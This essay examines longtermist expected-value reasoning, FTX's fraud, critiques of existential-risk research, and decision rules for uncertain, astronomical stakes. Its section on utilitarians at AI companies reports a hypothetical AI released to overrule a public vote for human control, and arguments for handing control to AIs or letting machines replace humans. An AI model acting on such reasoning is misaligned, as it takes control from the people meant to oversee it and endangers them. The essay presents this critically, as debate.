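Ellison's account is open to doubt. She was cooperating with prosecutors, and the defence asked jurors to consider whether witnesses like her were putting a sinister interpretation on decisions they had once supported. Soon after the collapse, Bankman-Fried himself said that the "ethics stuff" was "mostly a front", according to Futurism. If he meant his utilitarianism, then it was publicity and explains little about his decisions. But he may have meant that he had only pretended to respect ordinary moral rules, which would fit what Ellison said.

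Being risk-neutral doesn't by itself lead to theft, because it says nothing about whose money to bet. The more dangerous step is to give ownership and honesty no weight except through their consequences. Suppose a dollar does ten times as much good in charity as in a customer's account. Someone secretly bets a customer's dollar at double or nothing, planning to return the dollar and give away the winnings. If p is the chance of winning, the bet does more good than harm on average when

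10p > 1 − p,

which is true whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. But a theft that comes to light also ruins charities that relied on the money and makes people less willing to trust one another. If this wider damage is 100 times as bad as the customer's loss, the condition becomes

10p > 101(1 − p),

and p must be above 91%. So whether the theft seems justified depends mostly on an estimate of the wider damage. Nobody can measure that damage in advance, and a person who wants the money has a motive to underestimate it.

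The philosophy probably made the fraud easier to justify, at least for Ellison, who testified that it made her more willing to lie and steal over time. It can't fully explain the fraud, because plenty of people commit fraud without any moral theory, and most people who share Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk don't steal. Fortune (2023) reports that Ellison contrasted his view of rules with that of other utilitarians. The fraud also did great harm by utilitarian standards, so it shows how badly someone can apply the theory, not that the theory recommended fraud.

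After the sentencing, the philosopher Leif Wenar published an attack on effective altruism in *Wired*, which introduced it with a call to put Bankman-Fried's "ruinous philosophy" on trial too. In the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's reconstruction, Wenar mainly argued that aid charities also do harm and that their effects are uncertain. Those arguments would be just as strong if FTX had never existed. Schliesser (2024) argues, more relevantly, in *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* that the movement "went all in on SBF" and that the careers people take up in order to donate may themselves harm the poor. Whatever Bankman-Fried believed, organisations showed poor judgement in depending on one donor.

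### Cremer and Kemp on the founding approach

A different worry is that efforts to prevent existential catastrophe could bring one about. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at research centres on existential risk in Oxford and Cambridge when they released a long critique of their own field in 2021. In the published version, Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, trace the field's original approach to three beliefs:

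- Transhumanism: a future with the most advanced technology possible could contain enormous value, particularly through better, posthuman forms of life.
- Total utilitarianism: because total well-being is what counts, failing to realise that potential would be a catastrophe.
- Strong longtermism: people today have an overwhelming duty to make sure that this future comes about.

They call the combination the "techno-utopian approach" and think Bostrom's papers state it most clearly. They accept that some works in this tradition don't endorse every part of the approach.

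Cremer and Kemp's first concern is that the approach rules out the simplest way to avoid dangerous technology, which is not to build it. Bostrom counts permanent technological stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so for him giving up progress can't be a way to safety. Many authors also assume that nobody could stop progress. They recommend developing protective technologies first, although it is unclear how anyone could know years in advance which inventions will be safe. Cremer and Kemp answer that countries have held back a technology before. The United States used weather modification as a weapon in the Vietnam War, and a 1976 treaty seems to have curtailed further research. This criticism applies less well today, because people such as Elmore now campaign to pause AI for fear of an existential catastrophe.

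Another concern is that governments often suspend normal limits on their authority in response to a threat, and human extinction would be the greatest threat of all. Cremer and Kemp cite a study which found that more people died in natural disasters where governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. They also point out that the threat of nuclear war led the United States to give the president sole power to launch its nuclear weapons. These examples show that fear of catastrophe can concentrate power, but the officials involved were worried about national security, not trillions of future people.

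The closest link to longtermism is Bostrom's 2019 "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that some future invention might destroy civilisation by default, for example by making weapons of mass destruction easy to build at home. Bostrom discusses preventing this by having everyone wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, so that officers could intervene in time. The proposal applies only if such an invention is possible. But Bostrom published it in a policy journal and listed its policy implications, and an aspiring dictator could quote the argument and leave out the condition.

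### Whose values, and who decides?

Cremer and Kemp also argue that few people share the three beliefs. Only 23.6% of philosophers in one survey identified with consequentialism, and not all of those will be utilitarians. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men and the median age was in the early thirties, but this doesn't show how many people outside the organisation would agree with transhumanism. Studies have also tested whether the public thinks it good to add future people, and the results vary by context. Probably few people hold all three beliefs, but nobody has measured how many. Cremer and Kemp accept that this wouldn't make the beliefs false, but they argue that relying on one unusual view is risky when it might be wrong and everyone would bear the consequences.

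One suggested solution is Ord's proposal that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" about what kind of future it wants. Cremer and Kemp (2021) reply in *Democratising Risk* that this order doesn't work, because an existential risk is by definition a threat to humanity's potential, and people can't identify all such threats until they have decided what that potential is. Extinction is an easy case because almost everyone wants to avoid it, but people would disagree about whether a future without industry was a tragedy.

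Cremer and Kemp propose studying the causes of extinction separately from the question of how bad extinction would be. They also want researchers to state their moral assumptions, recruit people with different values, and put their recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens. These assemblies would contribute ideas and also act as a safeguard, because people are unlikely to vote for a policy that might kill them. Cremer and Kemp doubt that any diverse group would sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny increase in the chance of an intergalactic civilisation, although the techno-utopian approach could recommend doing so.

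This is a good argument for giving the public a veto over extreme measures, but a weaker one for expecting the public to identify the right risks. Cremer and Kemp cite theoretical work in which diverse groups solve problems better than groups of more accurate but similar people. But most people share the bias of scope insensitivity, so a larger group won't remove it. Future people also can't vote. And the country that gave its president sole control of nuclear weapons was a democracy, though Cremer and Kemp would call it a very imperfect one.

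### Utilitarians at AI companies

AI Frontiers published *Suicidal Compassion* in September 2026, and a forum post attributes the essay to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher. The essay argues that many people who develop AI lean towards total utilitarianism, which could imply that machines should replace humans. If AI systems can have experiences, and can produce more happiness than humans from the same resources, giving them everything might produce the most total happiness. The essay cites a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom that considers giving such beings 99.99% of resources and leaving humans the rest.

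The essay claims that some people at these companies might accept a higher risk of extinction for a better chance of a vast, happy future, not that anyone there wants humanity to die out. In its example, the public votes to keep humans in control of society, but utilitarian employees release an AI system that can overrule the vote because they trust the system's values more.

The evidence about what employees believe is thin. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, estimates that roughly one in ten people working in AI would accept the end of humanity because they expect machines to be morally better than people, and one in twenty because they expect machines to be fitter to survive. The essay cites no survey to support these estimates. It also lists personal ties between effective altruists and senior staff at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, including two marriages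 and a shared house. These ties don't show what anyone would do if human survival conflicted with total happiness.

Published arguments are better evidence of what people believe, though they come from a few individuals outside the companies. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs". Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, has written that a takeover by humans might be worse than one by AI, but he was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with democracy.

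One commenter on *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a post on the EA Forum, pointed out that effective altruists are almost obsessively worried about human extinction. A utilitarian may also doubt that machines can be happy, or fear that they will suffer. The commenter added that disliking a conclusion of impartial concern for everyone doesn't refute it, because slave owners would have disliked its conclusions too.

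Doubt about machine happiness doesn't settle the matter. If a galaxy of happy machines would be worth 1,000 times as much as a human future, even a 1% chance that replacing humans would produce one is worth ten human futures, unless the risk of machine suffering cancels it out. A better reply uses Bostrom's argument that safety matters far more than speed. A utilitarian who accepts it can wait for people to find out whether machines are conscious. The conflict remains only if human control would permanently rule out the machine future. The essay's concern is with that case, which nobody has had to face yet.

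The essay suggests that the US government might one day block the influence of utilitarian "insider threats" at AI companies. This remedy has its own dangers, because a government that restricted people's work over their moral philosophy to prevent extinction would be using the kind of exceptional power that Cremer and Kemp warn about.

### Could astronomical stakes justify violence?

Émile Torres, a philosopher who worked with several existential risk organisations before becoming a critic in 2019, thinks the greatest danger is violence. In FARSIGHT's *Treacherous Utopia*, Torres argues that if the future is worth astronomically more than the present, true believers could justify almost any harm that seemed to protect that future. Torres compares this with earlier utopian movements, including Nazism and the Taiping rebellion in nineteenth-century China, which killed tens of millions of people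 in pursuit of a promised paradise.

Torres's modern example is Yudkowsky, who argued in *Time* magazine that countries should be willing to attack data centres that break an international ban on advanced AI, even at some risk of nuclear war. According to Torres, the reasoning is that a nuclear war might kill five billion people but leave three billion to rebuild, while AI would kill everyone.

The example doesn't depend on counting future people if the danger from AI is as great as Yudkowsky believes. If the AI disaster were otherwise certain and an attack were sure to prevent it, the attack would save three billion of the people alive today even if it were sure to start the war. If the disaster had only a 10% chance of happening, it would kill 0.8 billion people on average, and the attack would save lives on average only if the chance of war were below 16% (0.8 ÷ 5). But someone who also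 counts 10^16 future lives, and expects the survivors to rebuild, would accept a certain war to remove that 10% risk. Torres is right that counting huge numbers of future people can justify mass killing that concern for people alive today would forbid.

It doesn't follow that longtermists are likely to act this way. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Bostrom's former institute in Oxford, told FARSIGHT that he had never met a longtermist who condoned violence. He added that religion, environmentalism and the pursuit of justice have all led to harm when people took them to extremes, and that critics should judge what people actually believe and do. The violent movements Torres names weren't longtermist, so they show only that utopian hopes can be dangerous. Justifying violence this way also requires confidence that it would work and wouldn't cause a worse catastrophe, and it's hard to be confident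 of that about a nuclear war. But people who turn to violence are often overconfident, so this requirement offers little protection.

### Firm rules for unreliable minds

Yudkowsky addressed this problem long before FTX existed, in the 2008 essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. It argues that people who seize power often sincerely believe they are doing it for the good of the group, then use it for themselves, because ancestors who behaved this way had more descendants. Yudkowsky calls human minds "corrupted hardware" for this reason. If you feel that cheating to gain power would help everyone, that feeling is poor evidence, since you would probably have it whether or not it was true. Yudkowsky concludes that people should follow the rule against cheating even when breaking it seems to be for the best.

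He applies this to a standard thought experiment in which killing one innocent person is certain to save five. He accepts that killing the one could be right for a mind without these biases, but refuses to say the same about himself, because no human could be that certain. This is consistent with his advice to shut up and multiply, because choosing between saving 400 people and a 90% chance of saving 500 doesn't involve lying, stealing or killing. The person choosing breaks no rule either way and has little to gain from a biased answer.

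Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the funder now called Coefficient Giving, gave a broader warning in September 2022, two months before FTX collapsed. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, he argues that maximising one thing means sacrificing everything else, which is a bad idea unless you are sure it is the right thing. Effective altruists try to maximise the good, but they disagree about what it is and can't reliably measure it. Karnofsky thought good judgement and moderation had mostly kept them out of serious trouble, but that their ideas included too little guidance on how to avoid it. He recommended deliberately adding pluralism and moderation.

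Yudkowsky would keep the goal but distrust people's judgement about when to break rules to pursue it. Karnofsky distrusts the goal too, so he also warns against mistakes that don't break any rule, such as neglecting friends or staking a whole movement on one cause.

### Can the calculation justify the rules that restrain it?

Yudkowsky argues that the rule against letting ends justify means is itself justified by its consequences, because humans who make exceptions tend to make bad ones. John Stuart Mill argued in the nineteenth century that people have had all of history to learn how murder and theft affect human happiness, so nobody has to work it out again when tempted.

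A simple model supports the case for following a rule without exception. Suppose that breaking the rule would do good in only 1 of every 100 cases in which someone is tempted to break it, and that the person judges each case correctly 90% of the time. In 10,000 cases, they will recognise 90 of the 100 real exceptions, but will also see an exception in 990 of the other 9,900 cases. Only 90 of the 1,080 apparent exceptions, or about 8%, are real. If a justified breach does as much good as an unjustified one does harm, it is better never to break the rule.

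The rule stops being worth following once a justified breach does more than 11 times as much good as an unjustified one does harm (990 ÷ 90). Existential risk can easily seem to meet that condition, because someone who compares 10^16 future lives with one broken promise will conclude that they should break the promise. The justification for the rule then fails in the cases where critics most want it to hold.

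But that comparison leaves out most of the harm a mistake could do. Someone who lies, steals or seizes power to prevent extinction may make extinction more likely, by discrediting the people working to prevent it or by provoking a war. If a mistaken breach of a moral rule endangers the same future that a justified one protects, the size of that future appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The 11-to-1 condition is then as hard to meet as it is in ordinary life. This is the best reason for a longtermist to obey ordinary moral rules, and it does not weaken as the estimated future population grows.

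The argument restrains only people who accept it. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Sam Bankman-Fried thought he was above basic ethics like ‘don’t lie,’* Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried knew how utilitarians try to justify rules against lying and stealing, and believed that the justifications "didn't work". A person who values honesty only for its results can always reconsider whether to be honest, and is most tempted to when a lot of money or power is at stake. Someone who also values honesty for its own sake, as Karnofsky's pluralism allows, has another reason to be honest, but is no longer simply maximising expected value.

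Laws and outside checks don't depend on what a person believes. Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that he could have repaid FTX's customers. Law360's *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction* reports that the court held this didn't matter given the evidence of fraud. A utilitarian can support laws against fraud for their good consequences without wanting each person to calculate whether to obey them.

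## How else could one form beliefs about risks that resist estimation?

Laws and moral rules limit how people may act on an expected-value calculation, but a funder still has to decide how much to trust the result. Several writers want to do as much good as possible but doubt that multiplying best guesses is a reliable way to work out how. Their alternatives are easiest to compare when applied to a single decision.

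A funder with $10 million could save 2,500 lives with bed nets, at $4,000 per life. It could instead pay for a network of laboratories that test sewage for new viruses, which would alert health ministries to outbreaks weeks earlier. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for pandemic spending imply that $10 million lowers the chance of extinction by 2 × 10^-11. If there would otherwise be 10^24 future people, the network saves 20 trillion lives in expectation, eight billion times as many as the nets. If only people alive today count, it saves about a sixth of a life in expectation, plus any lives it saves in outbreaks that wouldn't cause extinction.

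### Pulling a rough estimate towards a prior

A prior is what someone believes before seeing some piece of evidence. Karnofsky, who also co-founded GiveWell, argues in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that a rough estimate is only a noisy measurement, and that people should combine it with a prior about how much good such projects usually do. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate does something similar by adding ten imaginary average reviews, at 3.66 stars, to each beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, and one with a hundred five-star reviews scores 4.88.

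Karnofsky assumes that the true values of projects and the errors in estimates both follow normal distributions, or bell curves. If the prior has mean m and standard deviation s, and the estimate is X with an error of standard deviation e, the corrected value is

(m/s² + X/e²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/e²).

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, derived the formula for GiveWell and illustrated it with men's heights, which average 69 inches with a standard deviation of 3. If a very poor measurement, with an error of 30 inches, puts a man at 100 inches, the best guess is that he is 69.3 inches tall.

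Now take a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a project with an estimated value of 1,000. The estimate is so rough that its error is also 1,000, so the true value could easily be 0 or 2,000. The corrected value is

(1,000 ÷ 1,000²) ÷ (1 + 1 ÷ 1,000²) ≈ 0.001.

Someone who tried to be cautious by assuming a 99.99% chance that the project was worthless would still have valued it at 0.1, a hundred times as much. When the error is as large as the estimate, X, the formula becomes X/(X² + 1), which is 0.5 for an estimate of 1, about 0.1 for an estimate of 10 and 0.001 for an estimate of 1,000. A Pascal's mugger therefore makes the offer less attractive by naming a bigger number.

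A high estimate needs less correction when more evidence supports it. A hundred independent estimates of 10, each with an error of 10, have a combined error of 1 and a corrected value of 5. In a follow-up post, GiveWell uses the same mathematics to argue for examining charities from several different angles.

Some correction of this kind is clearly right, because a funder who picks the highest of several noisy estimates will usually pick one that is too high. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* discusses this problem using the example of an existential-risk grant. If ten projects all do the same amount of good and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 too high on average.

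### Priors with heavier tails

The size of the correction depends on the shape of the prior. Under a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, the probability that the true value is 1,000 or more is about 1 in 10^217,000, which rules out the claim before anyone looks at the evidence. This is the main objection in a 2013 reply, *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*. The reply quotes Carl Shulman's observation that vaccinating people in poor countries seems to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical lifesaving charity in rich ones. Under a normal prior, a charity that far above the median would be practically impossible.

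Shulman also argues that a prior on which no charity can be immensely valuable has an absurd consequence. Asteroid tracking would be immensely valuable if humanity had a long and populous future, so the prior implies that humanity has no such future. Nobody should be able to learn that from the usual results of charities.

A small change to the prior can greatly change the corrected value. Suppose a funder is 99.9% sure that the project in the earlier example is ordinary, but allows a 0.1% chance that it belongs to an exceptional class whose values have a standard deviation of 1,000. The estimate is too rough to help much in telling the two classes apart, so the probability of the exceptional class falls only to about 0.09%. If the project is in that class, its corrected value is 500. This brings the overall value to about 0.455, roughly 450 times the earlier figure.

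Karnofsky's test is whether the probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. If the probability falls in proportion to X^1.5, a claim 100 times as large is 1,000 times less likely, so it needs evidence only ten times as strong to have the same expected value. If the probability falls more slowly than X rises, larger claims have higher expected value without any extra evidence, which is the problem in Pascal's mugging. A commenter on *How much do you believe your results* adds that the correction matters little when true values vary far more than the errors do. This may be true for health programmes tested in trials, but the errors in estimates of existential risk are enormous too.

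The formula can also mislead when the prior and the estimate clash. One of Karnofsky's charts combines a prior centred on 0 with an estimate of 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. The corrected value is 5, which is very unlikely under either one. In the LessWrong comments on *Why We Can’t Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They’re Unbiased)*, Yudkowsky objects that the prior and the evidence can't both be right, so one should look for the mistake. This objection doesn't apply to the example with an error of 1,000, because such a rough estimate is compatible with a true value near zero. Correcting an estimate can also count the same doubt twice if the person who made it has already lowered it because high returns are rare.

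If the nets do 1 unit of good, the sewage network's estimated value is 8 billion units. Suppose the error in that estimate is just as large. With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the network is worth about one eight-billionth as much as the nets. With a 0.1% chance that it belongs to an exceptional class whose standard deviation is also 8 billion, it is worth about 3.6 million times as much as the nets. A probability that nobody can measure therefore reverses the advice. Commenting on *Bayesian adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity*, Karnofsky says he has always agreed with the title, since the possibility of a vast gain neither disqualifies a project nor shows that it is a good one.

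### One chain of reasoning or many arguments

Karnofsky never wanted funders to rely on the formula, because they would have to guess the prior. GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) describes how he reasons instead. In sequence thinking, a person builds one model of a decision, puts a best guess into each part and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, the person looks at the decision from several perspectives and weighs each conclusion by how reliable the perspective is. This limits the influence of unreliable arguments, so a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another counts for no more than a shaky one that it is ten times better.

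Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might help people settle space. A sequence thinker halves the estimate for vaccines twice, to allow for weak evidence and poor management. They cut the estimate for space research by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95%, for similar reasons and because experts and past experience favour vaccines. These discounts leave 1/4 of the first estimate and 1/8,000 of the second. Space research therefore still ranks higher if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high, which is easy to reach by assuming an astronomical population. A cluster thinker who knows the same facts treats the high estimate as one weak point in favour of space research, and chooses vaccines because the points in their favour are more reliable.

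The main reason for limiting each argument is that a long argument can fail at any step. Robin Hanson listed ten conditions that would make it worth signing up for cryonics, the preservation of dead bodies at low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, and gave each a probability between 50% and 80%. At 65% each, the chance that all ten hold is about 1.3%. If one of those probabilities should have been 1 in 100,000 instead, the chance falls to about 1 in 5 million. People are also more likely to overlook a condition than to add an unnecessary one, so these mistakes tend to make unusual plans look too good.

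Another reason is that people who discount their own conclusions do so with the same judgement that may have gone wrong. Karnofsky imagines a drunk person who has thought of a clever argument for jumping from a height. They would be unwise to estimate how much their drunkenness affects the argument and then jump if the expected value is still positive.

He still thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because it exposes assumptions, counters scope insensitivity and produces ideas that convention would suppress. He admits that he first took several arguments, including some about global catastrophic risks, for naive chains of logic and later found that people had researched them thoroughly. He investigates with sequence thinking and makes the final choice with cluster thinking.

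In *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky (2014) tries to give this a formal basis. He treats each perspective as a model with its own estimate and uncertainty, and gives the most uncertain models the least weight. But he works with medians because distributions with very fat tails gave unrealistically high means. This is a serious limitation, because an expected value is a mean, and someone who goes by the median needs a separate reason for ignoring it. Suppose a project's median effect is one life saved, and the base-10 logarithm of its effect follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. The mean is then about 23 billion lives.

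In the sewage case, a cluster thinker would treat the 20 trillion lives as one weak argument. They would also ask whether the network's staff are competent, whether epidemiologists support it, and whether similar systems have detected ordinary outbreaks. Good answers could make the network a better choice than nets, but the number of future lives alone could not.

The strongest objection to cluster thinking is that it hides some real differences in scale. Karnofsky concedes that "Charity A seems like the better organization" could carry as much weight as the claim that Charity B's goal is 200 billion times as important. The result also depends on how someone counts perspectives. Expert opinion, convention and past experience may all weigh against working on a new danger for the same reason, that it is new, and yet be counted as three arguments.

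### Dividing a budget between worldviews

A large funder can avoid choosing a single answer by putting substantial money behind each worldview that seems highly plausible, as Karnofsky proposes in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving, such as helping the global poor, helping farm animals or preventing global catastrophes.

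Part of his case is ordinary marginal reasoning. He guesses that in some causes, giving ten times as much would achieve only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a given sum does 5 units of good in the best one and 1 unit in each of the others. Putting ten times that sum into the best one produces 10 units, while spreading it equally produces 5 + 9 = 14. But if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others, concentrating the money does more good. In the sewage case the ratio is eight billion, so diminishing returns can't justify a split unless they are far steeper than in this example. Karnofsky accepts that a difference of several orders of magnitude would probably outweigh diminishing returns.

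The rest of the case is that worldviews don't share a common scale. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) used chickens to show that the same probabilities can lead to opposite conclusions depending on the unit of measurement. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a chicken's welfare matters 1% as much as a human's and a 50% chance that it doesn't matter at all. Measured in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a human on average, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 people. Measured in chicken lives, a human is worth 100 chickens if chickens matter and an astronomical number if they don't, so the average is astronomical and helping the 1,000 people is better.

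Karnofsky also imagines people with different values agreeing, before they know who will be rich, that whoever ends up with most of the money will fund everyone's best causes. If ten times the money does only twice the good, giving nine-tenths of a fortune to the other causes halves the good done for the rich person's own cause, while the others gain a great deal.

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* now lists four worldviews, for global health, global catastrophic risks, scientific progress and animals. Coefficient Giving generally divides money among them according to how credible each one seems, and accepts that this will not maximise impact by any single standard. In an earlier plan, Open Philanthropy expected to recommend at least half of its available capital for improving the long-term future and about 10% for straightforward charity, such as GiveWell's recommendations.

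Under this system, the sewage network competes with other projects for the catastrophic-risk budget, while bed nets are funded from a separate budget. This keeps astronomical numbers from drawing money away from global health, but someone must still judge how large each budget should be. Splitting concern for the future into two worldviews, one about pandemics and one about AI, might double its funding even though nothing about the world had changed. Coefficient Giving says that it has no precise formula for the shares and that smaller donors may do better to concentrate on one area.

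### Where Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed

Karnofsky defended these ideas in January 2014 against Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute. In the transcript, *conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014), they agree more than their reputations might suggest. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky both rejected arguments for donating that begin "if there's even a chance". Yudkowsky also accepted that *Astronomical Waste* should have warned readers not to assume that charities explicitly focused on existential risk are the best way to reduce it.

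Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much anyone can foresee. Karnofsky said, "The track record of visualizing where it's all going is really bad." He thought people who simply did good, without planning around a picture of the future, had a much better record. He expected a richer and more peaceful world to have more people free to notice strange dangers and deal with them. Yudkowsky thought the future would depend on something unlike anything happening now, probably advanced AI, and that economic growth would speed up both the danger and the protection against it.

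Karnofsky and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how to combine worldviews. Karnofsky would give two worldviews something closer to equal weight even if one implied that an action saved vastly more lives than the other did. Yudkowsky replied with the example of a "negative lottery ticket" that pays its buyer $1 but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of costing somebody else $1 million. Each ticket does $10 of harm on average. If everyone underweights small probabilities, everyone buys tickets and the harm happens regularly. Karnofsky answered that he treats reliable probabilities differently from unreliable ones. That works for tickets with known odds, but it doesn't protect against a rare disaster whose odds nobody has been able to measure.

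Yudkowsky's last argument was that anyone who could visit a flourishing civilisation among the stars would see at once that it contained most of the value there will ever be, and that people who can predict they would change their minds should do so now. Karnofsky replied that he often thinks an argument is probably wrong for reasons he can't yet name, and that he will probably see the flaw in ten years. This is sensible caution about speculative arguments, but someone could use it to dismiss any argument. Karnofsky partly avoided this problem by saying what would change his mind. For example, he would readily become more confident that people can settle space if most technically informed people thought so.

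Much of the dispute was about facts. Yudkowsky put the probability of an AI catastrophe above 50%, while Karnofsky thought advanced AI was overwhelmingly likely to turn out well. When Yudkowsky asked whether this difference could explain their whole disagreement, Karnofsky said it was possible.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed less about pandemics. Karnofsky drew a pie chart of possible bioterror disasters in which extinction was a thin slice and other global catastrophes made up the rest, and Yudkowsky didn't object. If the chart is right, a funder can judge the sewage network mainly by its effect on disasters that leave survivors, and the disagreement about 10^24 future people matters less.

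### Working on errors that people can correct

Masrani and Chugg reject probabilities for the far future, so they can't accept corrected estimates either. Their alternative also comes from Popper, who thought that knowledge grows when people propose solutions, look for mistakes in them and try again. In politics he favoured "piecemeal" reform, which tackles a present evil with limited, reversible changes. A funder who follows this approach chooses a problem that exists now, says in advance what would count as failure, starts on a small scale and stops or changes the project if it fails.

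Karnofsky also worries that in sequence thinking, the number that most affects the result, such as the value of settling space, is often the one people can learn least about. Donors then argue about it for years when they could be reducing other uncertainties.

Under the Popperian approach, the funder would first pilot the sewage network in a few cities. Researchers could record whether it detects each winter's influenza before hospitals do, and how often it raises a false alarm. If it does no better than the hospitals, the funder has lost a fraction of the $10 million and can buy nets with the rest.

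The obvious objection is Bostrom's point that nobody can learn from an extinction. A Popperian can reply that people also find errors through argument, simulation and near misses. A fire drill, for example, can reveal a locked exit before there is a fire. This reply works fairly well for pandemics because small outbreaks are common, but an engineered virus might evade a detection system that had passed every test with influenza. Researchers would still need rough judgements of probability to decide which imagined viruses to test for.

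Yudkowsky raised a related problem in the 2014 conversation. Karnofsky had suggested that faster progress in general might be safer, because more people work on protection than on attack and dangerous people would have less time to get lucky. Yudkowsky replied that governments invest in prevention only after something has gone badly wrong. If biotechnology advanced more slowly, the first serious accident would probably be smaller, and people would have longer to prepare for the next. Learning from mistakes therefore depends on small disasters happening before large ones.

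The Popperian approach is a good way to choose between projects of similar importance, but it is a poor test of importance itself. Nobody could learn from a danger that has no survivable version, so the approach would give that danger the least attention.

### Looking for plans that work in many models

People can use robust decision-making without agreeing on one model or on the probabilities of several. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed it for problems such as climate policy, where experts disagree about how the system works. Analysts test a plan against many possible futures, look for the conditions under which it fails, change the plan to deal with them and test it again. They prefer a plan that does acceptably in most of the futures to one that is best in the most likely future but terrible in others.

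Here is a small version for the $10 million, with invented figures for lives saved among people alive today.

| Plan | No large outbreak | Large outbreak, governments act on the warning | Large outbreak, governments ignore the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nets | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| All network | 100 | 50,000 | 100 |
| Half each | 1,300 | 26,250 | 1,300 |

If the funder wants to save at least 1,000 lives whatever happens, spending everything on the network misses that goal in two of the three futures. Splitting the money meets it in all three and keeps half of the possible gain. The table also shows a weakness in the network, which is that a warning is useless if nobody acts on it. The funder could therefore spend part of the money on agreeing a response with health ministries in advance. Someone who only compared expected values might never look for that improvement.

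The method still requires judgement, because someone has to decide which futures to include and what result is acceptable. Adding a future in which the network's laboratories accidentally release a virus may make the split fail too, and raising the minimum to 2,000 lives means that only the nets pass. No plan will pass if analysts include every disaster they can imagine, but leaving out the implausible ones means using rough probabilities after all.

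Astronomical stakes also cause problems for a common version of the method, which compares plans by regret, the gap between a plan's result and the best result available in the same future. If one future contains 10^24 lives that the network could save, the regret from buying nets in that future exceeds every other figure in the table. Minimising the largest regret then means giving everything to the network, even if that future is extremely unlikely. Judging plans by a fixed minimum of 1,000 lives saved avoids this, but ignores any lives saved above that minimum.

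### Comparing the advice

The table shows what a funder would probably do with the $10 million under each approach.

| Approach | Likely decision |
|---|---|
| Multiplying best guesses, with 10^24 future people | Give everything to the network |
| Correcting towards a normal prior | Buy nets |
| Correcting towards a prior with a heavy enough tail | Give everything to the network |
| Cluster thinking | Fund the network if several independent arguments support it |
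| Worldview diversification | Compare the network with other work on catastrophic risks, and buy nets from a separate budget |
| Error correction | Pay for a pilot and expand it if it detects ordinary outbreaks early |
| Robust decision-making | Split the money and arrange in advance for governments to respond |

Several of these approaches leave room for some spending on the network, mostly because it would also be useful in outbreaks that people survive. They would be much less favourable to a sealed refuge where a few hundred people could live through a pandemic that killed everyone else, even though multiplying by 10^24 could make the refuge look better than the network. A cluster thinker would find only one argument for the refuge, a Popperian could test its air filters but not whether it would serve its purpose, and it would save nobody in nearly every future that a robust analysis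 considered. Under these approaches, its best chance of funding would be from a budget already set aside for catastrophic risks, or from a funder whose prior had a heavy enough tail.

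## Which other rules of choice have been proposed, and what do they cost?

Correcting an estimate or limiting its influence makes sense for someone who distrusts it. Now suppose the figures are right, and a donor can either save 1,000 lives for certain or take a 1 in 10 billion chance of securing 10^16 future lives. The long shot is worth

10^-10 × 10^16 = 1,000,000 lives

in expectation, a thousand times as many as the sure thing. A donor who would still rather save the 1,000 needs some rule other than maximising the expected number of lives. Philosophers have proposed several, and because of the trilemma for tiny probabilities, all of them have strange results somewhere.

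### Putting a ceiling on value

The donor can keep multiplying but use a utility function with an upper limit. For example, let the utility of saving n lives be

n ÷ (n + K),

which gets closer to 1 as n grows and equals one half when n is K. If K is 10 billion, saving 1,000 lives has a utility of about 10^-7. The long shot's prize has a utility of almost 1, but a 1 in 10 billion chance of it is worth only 10^-10, so the sure thing is a thousand times better. This donor would still prefer Yudkowsky's 90% chance of saving 500 people to saving 400.

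But if K is above about 10 trillion, the long shot is better again, and the axioms of expected utility theory don't determine what K should be. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, points out that they even allow someone to prefer a 51% chance of saving 10 people to a 50% chance of saving 1,000. A low K is also hard to defend morally. With K at 10 billion, all the lives after the first 100 billion, however many there are, add at most a tenth as much value as the first 100 billion.

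If the ceiling applies to everyone who ever lives, it creates the problem Beckstead and Thomas raised about remote galaxies. If 100 trillion people had once lived in such a galaxy, the total would already be close to the ceiling. The sure thing would lose more of its value than the long shot, leaving the long shot about ten times better.

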